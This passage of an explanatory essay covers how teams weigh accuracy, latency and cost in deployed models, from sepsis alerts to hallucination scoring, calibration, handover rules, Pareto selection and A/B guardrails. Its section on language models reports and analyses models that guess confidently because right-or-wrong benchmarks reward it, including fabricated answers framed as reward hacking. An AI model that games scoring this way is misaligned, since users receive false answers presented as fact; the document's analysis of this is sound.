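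A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 100 have unclear symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 50 of the unclear ones within three hours, and speed doesn't affect survival. Of the 130 patients confirmed within three hours, 18 die (13.8%), compared with 12 of the other 70 (17.1%). This 3.3-point difference is the same as in the study. The study's adjustment should have removed at least some of this effect, so the example gives no reason to think the whole benefit is false. But the adjustment may have missed some of the effect, because hospital records may not show how puzzling a patient looked or how busy the ward was.

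The TREWS comparison also has no group without alerts. It compares fast responses with slow ones, so even if fast responses save lives, it can't show how many patients would have died without TREWS.

A comparison of deaths before and after a hospital installs a sepsis alert includes a period without alerts, but the hospital often also trains its staff and revises its treatment rules in the same year, which could also affect deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling makes the estimate more precise but can't remove a bias that the studies share.

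Random assignment can separate the effect of the alerts from these other changes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found only one randomized trial among 11 studies. In that trial, conducted at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but not that they reduce deaths.

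A trial to test whether alerts reduce deaths would have to be large, but it would be feasible. If alerts lowered the death rate from 17.6% to 14.3%, the difference in the TREWS study, a trial would need about 1,900 sepsis patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight cases a day, as in the Michigan data, one health system could enrol them in about 16 months. The trial would take longer if it assigned whole wards instead of individual patients, which may be necessary because nurses who get alerts for some patients may watch the others more closely.

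## Language models that guess when they do not know

A nurse who gets a false sepsis alert can check the patient and dismiss it, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually goes straight to the person who asked, who may be unable to tell that it is wrong. For many services, a model that sometimes replies "I don't know" is therefore safer than one that always answers. However, a test that counts only right answers gives "I don't know" zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

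### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If the two models had learned the same facts, only about 4% of o4-mini's answers to questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined were right. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would have put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

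This comparison is based on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in two steps, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can't work out a birthday it never read. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

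This bound assumes that abstentions are about as rare in the model's output as in its training text. A model can avoid the errors by abstaining more often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

After pretraining, developers train their models further and try to raise their test scores. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while a model that abstains earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores better on average for any question that a model has some chance of getting right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might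 still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained false claims.

Developers already had special tests for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of them won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and that the scoring of those benchmarks should change. Nature published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

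### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected value is

p − (1 − p) · c

This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and the model should always guess. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% when the penalty is three times the reward and to 90% when it is nine times. As with the bank's card payments, the threshold depends only on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes, which here are giving a wrong answer and withholding a right one.

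Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a threshold, t, in each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule solved for c. Some exams, such as India's JEE, already deduct marks for wrong answers and tell students so in advance. Without a stated threshold, a model that answers often would score best under a low penalty, and one that often abstains would score best under a high penalty. With a stated threshold, a single model could score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers.

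The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Because 80% is above the 75% threshold, the model answers all 100. It gains 60 points and loses 120, while abstaining would have lost nothing. A correction like those used for click predictions could lower the 80% to 60%, and the model would then abstain.

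A team can also test a model without asking it to state its confidence, by giving it the same questions with different confidence thresholds for answering. If the model answers 400 of 1,000 questions at a 90% threshold and gets 320 right, its answers are only 80% accurate, so it is still guessing too much. Kalai and colleagues call the property this test measures behavioural calibration.

They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that confuses two people. A service can partly fix this by setting a different penalty for errors on each kind of question, for example a much higher one for drug doses than for opening hours.

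### The AA-Omniscience test

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and each model gets one attempt at each, according to Artificial Analysis. The models write their own answers and may decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

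hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

It is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it did not answer correctly, including any it left unanswered. By this formula, the SimpleQA results above give o4-mini a rate of 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33%. The test also has a net score from −100 to 100, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones and corresponds to c = 1.

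*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that only three models scored above zero on the first version of the benchmark. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, which gave it a higher net score of about −6.

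Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The table combines figures from the results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus's accuracy, Fable's hallucination rate and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published numbers. The last column shows what each model would score if 3 points were deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if c = 3 |
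|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Fable ranks first by accuracy and Carbon third, but they swap places when ranked by net score. Carbon overtakes both Claude models once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 times the credit for a right one. When the penalty is more than about 4 times the credit, Argon, the least accurate of the four, does best.

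In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, so the newer model guessed on a larger share of the questions it could not answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. With its hallucination rate, it would need to answer about 71% of the questions correctly to match Carbon's net score.

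The hallucination rate alone can mislead a team. It is 50% both for a model that gets 90 questions right, gets 5 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered, and for one that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and leaves 45 unanswered. Users care more about the share of the answers they receive that are wrong. Leaving aside partly right answers, that share is about 4% for Argon, 7% for Carbon, 21% for Opus and 24% for Fable.

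Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience gets 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucinations gets 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With these weights, if a model gets half of the questions right and abstains on the rest, a guess raises its index score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though it affects only 15% of the index. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge that gives credit only for right answers.

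### Whether different scoring would stop the guessing

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not that this grading caused today's models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two in an experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer to either kind of question, but the honest replies differ.

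Benchmarks may not be the only incentive to guess. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores the chatbot's answers and usually learns from people's ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if the reward model scores long, confident answers higher than accurate ones, training will encourage detailed fabrications. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove that incentive.

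Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a Transformer only continues patterns of words and can't detect when it lacks the facts. Incentives might make it guess less often, but it would have no basis for deciding when to abstain. They propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured collection of facts and blocks any answer that fails. They report that this prevented all false answers in their tests. A shop could check delivery dates against its order records this way, but the method can't confirm facts missing from the collection.

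Recent models make the strong version of this objection hard to maintain. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower. On the revised version, Carbon and Argon had rates of 11% and 4%. Carbon still answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it was not refusing everything. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research that found signals of uncertainty inside language models. Changed incentives are only one possible reason for Google's improvement, but the improvement shows that a high rate of guessing is not a fixed property of language models.

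Another objection is that abstaining may be bad for business. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports researcher Wei Xing's view that OpenAI's remedies may suit systems that run critical business operations, where a hallucination costs far more than the computing needed to estimate uncertainty. In consumer chatbots, according to the article, the remedies could raise costs and alienate users. A team can account for this risk by including a penalty for each abstention in its calculation.

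### Choosing between a bold model and a cautious one

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for customer support. On its own test questions, Model A is right on 70%, wrong on 18% and abstains on 12%. Model B is right on 60%, wrong on 4% and abstains on 36%. If abstaining is free, their average scores are

A: 0.70 − 0.18c  B: 0.60 − 0.04c

B is better when 0.14c is greater than 0.10, which means when a wrong answer costs more than about 0.71 of what a right one earns. If each abstention costs h, A loses another 0.12h and B another 0.36h. B is then better when

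c > 0.71 + 1.71h

Suppose a right answer saves the company $4, a wrong one costs $10 in refunds and repeat calls, and an abstention costs $1 because the customer has to wait for a person. Then h is 0.25 and c is 2.5, well above the break-even of 1.14, so B is the better choice. It is worth $164 per 100 questions, compared with $88 for A. If many customers give up when the chatbot declines to answer, and each abstention costs $5 instead, the break-even rises to 2.86 and A becomes the better choice, at $40 compared with $20 for B.

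The company can change A's behaviour by withholding the answers in which A has the least confidence. If the 20 least confident answers per 100 questions include 15 wrong and 5 right, withholding them leaves A right on 65% of questions and wrong on 3%. A would then beat B on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The team should therefore choose the best confidence threshold for each model before comparing them.

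### Where a confidence estimate comes from

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to use the probability it gives each token as it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 80% give 72%. This needs almost no extra computing, but it measures confidence in a particular wording. If a model gives 45% to "30 September" and 45% to "September 30", it has 90% confidence in the date, but this method would report only 45% for either answer.

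Training a model to be a good assistant can also make these probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 comparison of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of wording. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Pretraining penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, but rewarding only right answers does not.

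A service can also ask the model to state its confidence. This is possible even if the provider doesn't share token probabilities. However, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls stated confidence "notoriously poorly calibrated". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes overconfidence partly to training that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, and partly to models having no mechanisms for estimating what they don't know.

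Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, which is the aim of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The reward must be highest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. Subtracting the log loss used for click predictions from the reward would achieve this. So would subtracting the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the average Brier penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%.

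The third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so a check for agreement would have exposed the guessing. They also asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so at least half of its answers were the same wrong number.

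Results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this weakness remains in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.5% right on all four tries. If its errors had been spread randomly over the questions, it would have got only about 91% right on all four, so most of its errors must have been on questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking again would have given little warning of these errors unless the wrong answers differed, and it multiplies the cost of every question.

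*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents tools for estimating confidence, including scores based on the text alone, token probabilities, a second language model acting as judge, and combinations of these. A team can compare these methods on a few hundred of its own questions with known answers by checking how many of the wrong answers are among those with the lowest confidence. The ranking of answers by confidence matters more than the raw percentages, which recalibration can correct.

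### Handing over uncertain cases

Instead of replying "I don't know", a service can pass an uncertain case to a stronger model or a person. Let q be the chance that the stronger option gets the case right, and k its extra cost, measured in right answers. Handing over is better than using the first model's answer when

p < q − k / (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and using a stronger model that is right 90% of the time deducts a further 0.1. The service should then hand over any case in which the first model's confidence is below 87.5%.

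The 90% must be the stronger model's accuracy on the cases that the service hands over, which tend to be hard. If the model is right on only 70% of them, using it has an expected value of −0.3 per case, which is worse than abstaining. Sending them to a person who is right 98% of the time at a cost of 0.8 per case would have an expected value of 0.12, so the service should do that even though a person costs eight times as much as the model.

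Handing only the hard cases to a larger model can save a lot of money when most cases are easy. Roitman writes that small models built for simple decisions can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically takes 0.5 to 5 seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. Suppose the small model takes 50 milliseconds, the large one takes 2 seconds and costs 100 times as much, and the service hands over 20% of requests. Compared with using the large model for everything, the average cost falls by 79% and the average latency falls from 2 seconds to 0.45. But more than a tenth of requests now wait for both models, so the p90 rises to 2.05 seconds, and a service with a hard limit on its p90 would gain nothing in speed.

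Dividing work between models can also reduce costs on more complex tasks. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, released in October 2026, uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for coding. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at half the cost per task. That result covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from recognizing uncertain cases.

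When staff answer the questions a model declines, their time limits how many it can decline, as it did with sepsis alerts. At 10,000 questions a day, Model A in the earlier example would hand over 1,200 and Model B 3,600. If each takes a person five minutes, A creates 100 hours of work a day and B 300. A company with staff for only 1,200 cases could send the questions B declines to a stronger model first, and pass on to staff only those on which that model is also uncertain.

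None of this catches errors that the model makes with high confidence. To estimate how common they are, the company can have staff check a random sample of the confident answers. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the error rate among confident answers is about 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. The company should repeat the check whenever it changes models, because a new model can make more errors above the same confidence threshold.

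## How teams decide which requirement comes first

The company choosing a support chatbot in the last section could compare its candidates in dollars, because it had put a price on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Many teams have no such prices, and they also have to weigh speed and running costs. In this invented example, a company can use any of four models to answer customers' questions:

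| Model | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 requests | p99 latency | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80 | 900 ms | $4.00 |
| B | 90% | 100 | 280 ms | $1.50 |
| C | 88% | 120 | 120 ms | $0.40 |
| D | 87% | 130 | 300 ms | $1.00 |

A is the most accurate, while C is the fastest and cheapest. Which one the company should use depends on the rule it applies.

### Hard limits, then the best score

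The company could set a hard limit and choose the most accurate model that meets it, a rule that is easy to explain and check. If 99% of answers must arrive within 300 milliseconds, the company rejects A and chooses B. Google's 60-millisecond limit for Smart Compose ruled out slow models in the same way.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores how far a model beats a limit. C answers in less than half of B's time at about a quarter of the cost, but this doesn't count in C's favor. The rule would also reject a model with a p99 of 301 milliseconds even if it never made a mistake. D only just passes, and a second test could easily put it over the limit, because the p99 in a test of 1,000 requests depends on the slowest ten or so.

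Several limits together may rule out every candidate. If the company also required at least 90% accuracy and a cost of at most $1.00, it would have to reject all four models and find some other way to decide which limit to relax.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum combines all the requirements in one score. The company could rescale each column so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then give accuracy half of the weight and latency and cost a quarter each. The table shows the scores with A in the comparison and without it:

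| Model | All four models | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | – |
| B | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.11 |

B wins when A is in the comparison and C wins when it isn't, although B and C haven't changed. B's $1.50 scores well on cost next to A's $4.00, but without A, B is the most expensive candidate and gets 0 for cost. Including a model that the company had already ruled out as too slow could therefore change which of the others it used.

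Fixing the scales in advance prevents this reversal, but the company still has to justify its weights. A weighted sum also lets a strength on one requirement offset a weakness on any other, so a very cheap model can rank first even if its answers are poor.

Companies that run A/B tests sometimes combine their metrics in this way and call the result an overall evaluation criterion. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, warn that designing a good one usually takes long research and broad agreement within the company. A large company's products may also differ too much for one formula, and staff can find it hard to understand why a complicated score changed.

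### A price on each error, delay and request

Prices are weights with a meaning that people can check. If an error costs e dollars and a second of waiting costs d dollars, the company should choose the model with the lowest

total cost = running cost + e · errors + d · seconds of waiting

B makes 20 fewer errors than C per 1,000 requests and costs $1.10 more. If we ignore delay for now, B is worth choosing over C when an error costs more than 5.5 cents. A makes 20 fewer errors than B for another $2.50, so it is worth choosing over B only when an error costs more than 12.5 cents.

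The company doesn't need to know exactly what an error costs. If its estimates range from 20 cents to $2, B beats C across the whole range. If they range from 2 to 10 cents, the company should refine its estimate of error costs before it spends time on better latency tests.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. If the company tested B and C on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the 2-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. A true difference of 1 point would double the break-even price to 11 cents.

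A single price also works only if all errors are about equally bad. If they aren't, the company needs a separate price for each kind, as it does for language models that guess. Net benefit, the measure used for sepsis alerts, also depends on such a price. Some requirements can't be priced, because the law doesn't let a company pay to ignore them.

### What would justify relaxing the limit

If each error costs the company 50 cents, A's 20 fewer errors per 1,000 requests save $10.00 compared with B, or $7.50 after A's higher running cost. Relaxing the 300-millisecond limit makes sense if the extra waiting costs the company less than $7.50 per 1,000 requests.

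If the service earns $1,000 in profit per 1,000 requests, it can afford to lose 0.75% of that profit by using A. Booking.com lost about 0.5% of its conversions when its pages became 30% slower, and A's p99 latency is more than three times B's. A shop with customers like Booking.com's should probably keep the latency limit, but a company that answers emails overnight would lose nothing by dropping it.

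The company should also find out where the limit came from. If another program stops waiting after 300 milliseconds, a later answer is useless, however accurate. If someone chose 300 because it sounded fast, the company can test the limit before spending anything on A by delaying B's answers for a small share of customers and measuring how many leave.

The company may also be able to use A without breaking the limit by running both models on every request and using B's answer whenever A hasn't finished in time. If A finishes in time for 80% of requests, and the slow ones are no harder than the rest, accuracy is 0.8 · 92% + 0.2 · 90% = 91.6%. Per 1,000 requests, the pair makes 16 fewer errors than B alone and costs $4.00 more, or 25 cents per error avoided. If each error costs the company 50 cents, the pair saves a net $4.00 per 1,000 requests.

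### What the Pareto frontier leaves open

C is more accurate, faster and cheaper than D, so the company can reject D without setting any prices or weights. The remaining models, A, B and C, form the Pareto frontier, which means no other candidate is at least as good as any one of them on every requirement and better on at least one. The frontier doesn't determine which of the three to use, because that depends on what errors and delays cost.

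Adding a requirement can bring a rejected model back, and with enough requirements almost every candidate is best at something. If the company wanted to keep customers' data on its own servers, and D were the only model that could run there, D would be on the frontier again.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares ways to sort texts into fixed categories. Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned three small language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on labelled examples, and gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructions and, in some runs, a few examples. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds).

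F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On three of the four datasets, a small model was at least as accurate as the large ones, faster and far cheaper, so there was no trade-off to make. On news topics, for example, RoBERTa had an F1 of 94.6% at $10 per million requests, while the best large model had 91.4% at $441.

The fourth dataset consists of film reviews that a model has to label as positive or negative. The large models in this table received no examples:

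| Model | Accuracy | Median latency | p99 latency | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.74% | 235 ms | 656 ms | $12 |
| RoBERTa | 94.84% | 622 ms | 1,699 ms | $33 |
| GPT-4o | 96.11% | 345 ms | 901 ms | $843 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.45% | 1,313 ms | 2,568 ms | $1,175 |

All seven configurations in the study are on the frontier of F1, median latency and cost for this dataset, so the frontier doesn't rule any of them out. Giving GPT-4o examples nearly doubled its cost and raised its F1 by 0.05 points, which is within the variation between runs. The version with examples is still on the frontier because any difference in a score counts, even if it could be due to that variation.

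To choose a single model, Valdes Gonzalez used the score

U = (F1 / cost) · exp(−median latency / τ)

where a smaller τ penalizes delay more heavily. DistilBERT came first on every dataset, for every τ he tried. But dividing by cost makes this result almost inevitable. A model with half the F1 at a third of the cost would score higher still. A program that labelled every film review positive would have an F1 of about 33% and cost almost nothing, so it would beat all seven configurations.

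Comparing the cost of avoiding each error is more useful than comparing the scores. Per million reviews, RoBERTa makes 21,000 fewer errors than DistilBERT for about $21 more, or a tenth of a cent per error avoided. GPT-4o makes 12,700 fewer errors than RoBERTa for another $810, or 6.4 cents per error avoided. It was also faster than RoBERTa on these reviews, because the small models ran on only two processor cores. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice if a mislabelled review costs more than 6.4 cents, even though its score ranked fourth.

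The break-even is based on January 2026 prices and would drop to 0.4 cents if GPT-4o's price fell by 90%. The comparison also leaves out the cost of labelling the 25,000 reviews used to train the small models. At 5 cents per label, that would be $1,250, and a company would need to run about 1.5 million requests through RoBERTa to recover it.

### Cheap checks before costly measurements

In practice, the company has to measure the figures it has so far been given for each candidate. It may have dozens of candidates, because the same model can run on different software and hardware. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of ResNet-152, an image model, on one small computer board. The model took 2.3 milliseconds per image with one software package and 285.5 with another, and its accuracy ranged from 72.0% to 76.6%.

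Their procedure combines several of the rules above:

1. Reject every candidate that is not accurate enough or needs too much memory.
2. Measure the latency and energy use of the others on the target hardware, and reject any that exceed a limit.
3. Remove the candidates that are not on the Pareto frontier.
4. Rank the rest with a weighted formula and take the top one.

Accuracy and memory come first because they are usually quick to check. Suppose there are 60 candidates, an accuracy test takes 10 minutes and a latency and energy test takes 2 hours. Running both tests on every candidate takes 130 hours. If the accuracy test runs first and removes 45 candidates, the total falls to 40 hours.

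The cheapest check isn't always the best one to start with, because it may reject almost nothing. If two checks cost c₁ and c₂ and independently reject shares r₁ and r₂ of the candidates, starting with the first check is cheaper on average when

c₁ / r₁ < c₂ / r₂

For a chatbot, a team may reverse the order and test latency first. A latency test takes minutes, while an accuracy test can take days if experts have to read the answers. The accuracy test has to use the same software as the service. Otherwise a team could approve ResNet-152 at 76.6% accuracy and deploy it at 72.0%.

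The ranking formula in the last step is

PEI = A^a · Q^q / (P^p · M^m)

where A is accuracy, Q throughput, P power and M memory, and the exponents are the weights. Changing units, for example from watts to milliwatts, doesn't affect the order. The formula rewards percentage changes, which makes accuracy awkward. Going from C to B in the four-model example raises accuracy by only 2.3% but multiplies the cost by 3.75. In a formula of this kind with cost in place of power and memory, and throughput left out, accuracy would need 59 times the weight of cost for B to win. With the error rate instead of accuracy, a ratio of about 7 would be enough.

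One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. The formula can rank the dominated candidate higher, contrary to what Singh and colleagues state, because their dominance test uses latency and energy while the formula uses throughput and power. Suppose two candidates have the same accuracy and memory, but one needs 5 milliseconds at 30 watts (0.15 joules) and the other needs 10 milliseconds at 20 watts (0.20 joules). The first is better on both latency and energy, but if power has twice the weight of throughput, the formula ranks the second higher. Step 3 removes the second candidate before the ranking, so the procedure still works if the team keeps the steps in order.

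Teams often still have to choose between options on the frontier. On the same board, the image model Swin-T took 3.95 milliseconds and 0.108 joules per image with the software TensorRT, and 5.28 milliseconds and 0.085 joules with TVM. Only TensorRT would meet a 4-millisecond limit, but a battery-powered device might do better with TVM, which was also 2.1 points more accurate.

The team should measure all latencies under the same conditions. Singh and colleagues warn that published "latency" can mean the time for one input, the median for a batch, or a p99 that includes waiting in a queue, so they compare exact figures only within a single study.

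### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

After choosing B, the company would still want to test it on real customers. If C is already in service, B might solve more problems than C but also make more customers give up waiting. To limit that risk, the company could use a guardrail metric, which must not worsen by more than a set margin while the team tries to improve something else.

Many A/B tests track several metrics, and the usual statistical corrections for this assume that a team will launch if any of them improves, as Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* points out. That assumption is no help when one metric improves and another gets worse. Schultzberg and colleagues describe the rule that Spotify uses instead. It recommends a launch if

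- at least one success metric clearly improves,
- every guardrail metric passes its test,
- no metric clearly deteriorates, and
- checks of the experiment itself, such as whether the two groups have the intended sizes, find no fault.

The guardrail test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the change harms the metric by at least the margin. If δ is the true change in the metric, with positive values meaning improvement, and m is the margin, this assumption is δ ≤ −m. The change passes only if the data rule out this assumption.

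Suppose B may lower the share of customers who finish a conversation by less than 0.5 percentage points. These are three possible results:

| 90% interval for the change | Guardrail test | Test for deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.2 points | Passes | No clear harm |
| −0.9 to +0.3 points | Does not pass | No clear harm |
| −0.4 to −0.1 points | Passes | Clear harm |

In the second case there may be no harm, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than 0.5 points. In the third, B is almost certainly slightly worse, but by less than the company had agreed to accept. Spotify runs both tests on its guardrail metrics, so its staff would see the harm.

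Each extra guardrail makes a test harder to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. To keep the overall chance at 80%, the change needs a 96% chance of passing each one, which takes about 87% more users by the standard sample-size formula.

Inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm, according to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* (2026). It recommends starting with tests for clear deterioration, which need no margin. Even a sensible margin can let losses build up. Ten launches that each slow a service by 2% make it 22% slower, although each would pass a 3% margin.

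A guardrail is softer than a hard limit because failing one usually leads to a discussion. InfoQ (2021) reported that Airbnb's guardrail system flagged about 25 experiments a month, of which the company eventually stopped about five. Spotify says it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. That figure includes experiments in which the success metric hadn't improved, so it doesn't show how often a guardrail stops a change that would otherwise have launched.

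### Two systems that passed over a better or equal score

The US retailer Target uses a language model to look for bad product recommendations, such as diapers offered to someone viewing beer. The system, MOSS, scores each recommendation from 1 to 10 and alerts staff to the low ones. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, tested two prompts for OpenAI's model o3 on about 420 recommendations that people had labelled. They deployed the prompt with the lower scores:

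| | Original prompt | Deployed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| AUC | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| Bad recommendations found | 75% | 58% |
| Alerts that were right | 57% | 53% |
| Share of recommendations flagged | 24.1% | 20.3% |

They give three reasons. The deployed prompt produces fewer alerts, so staff can keep up with them. A program can read the prompt's answers more reliably. It also raises fewer false alarms for related items, the type of recommendation that MOSS checks most often.

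The first reason is weak on its own. Based on the published rates, the original prompt raised about 101 alerts, 58 of them correct, and the deployed one raised about 85, 45 of them correct. Most of the alerts that disappeared were correct. If staff had used the original prompt and discarded 16 alerts at random, they would still have had about 49 correct alerts, more than the 45 from the deployed prompt.

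The case for the deployed prompt therefore depends on the other two reasons. The test set had equal numbers of three types of recommendation, but related items are more common in service, so the test understates any improvement on them. The service also can't use an answer that a program can't read. Target could check the decision by weighting the test results to match real traffic. The margins of error for the two prompts overlap, so the true difference may be smaller than the table suggests.

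The choice applies only to o3. The same changes to the prompt lowered GPT-5's AUC from 0.836 to 0.528, close to guessing.

Meta had an easier decision with LEAP, a system that predicts how fast a training job will run on each of more than 20 types of hardware. *Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares boosted decision trees (small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) with a neural network that also takes a diagram of the job's calculations as input. Both models predicted the speed of 77.4% of jobs to within 20% of the measured value.

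The neural network needed a GPU, about 400 gigabytes of stored diagrams and more time per prediction. The trees run on an ordinary processor inside the program that launches the jobs, so Meta chose them. They were as accurate as the neural network and better on every other requirement in that comparison.

In another test, the neural network coped better with unfamiliar models. When the engineers removed one family of models from the training data, the trees' accuracy on that family fell by 49.7 points and the neural network's by 37.0. If handling unfamiliar models counts as a requirement, both systems are on the frontier. Askari and colleagues suggest that a future version could send only jobs with unfamiliar models to the neural network. The evidence is limited to 312 job attempts on one day.

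### What practitioners report

Habibullah and Horkoff interviewed ten practitioners for *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021) and concluded that industry had few established ways to identify or measure requirements such as speed and fairness. More recent studies show that which requirements teams put first depends heavily on the kind of service.

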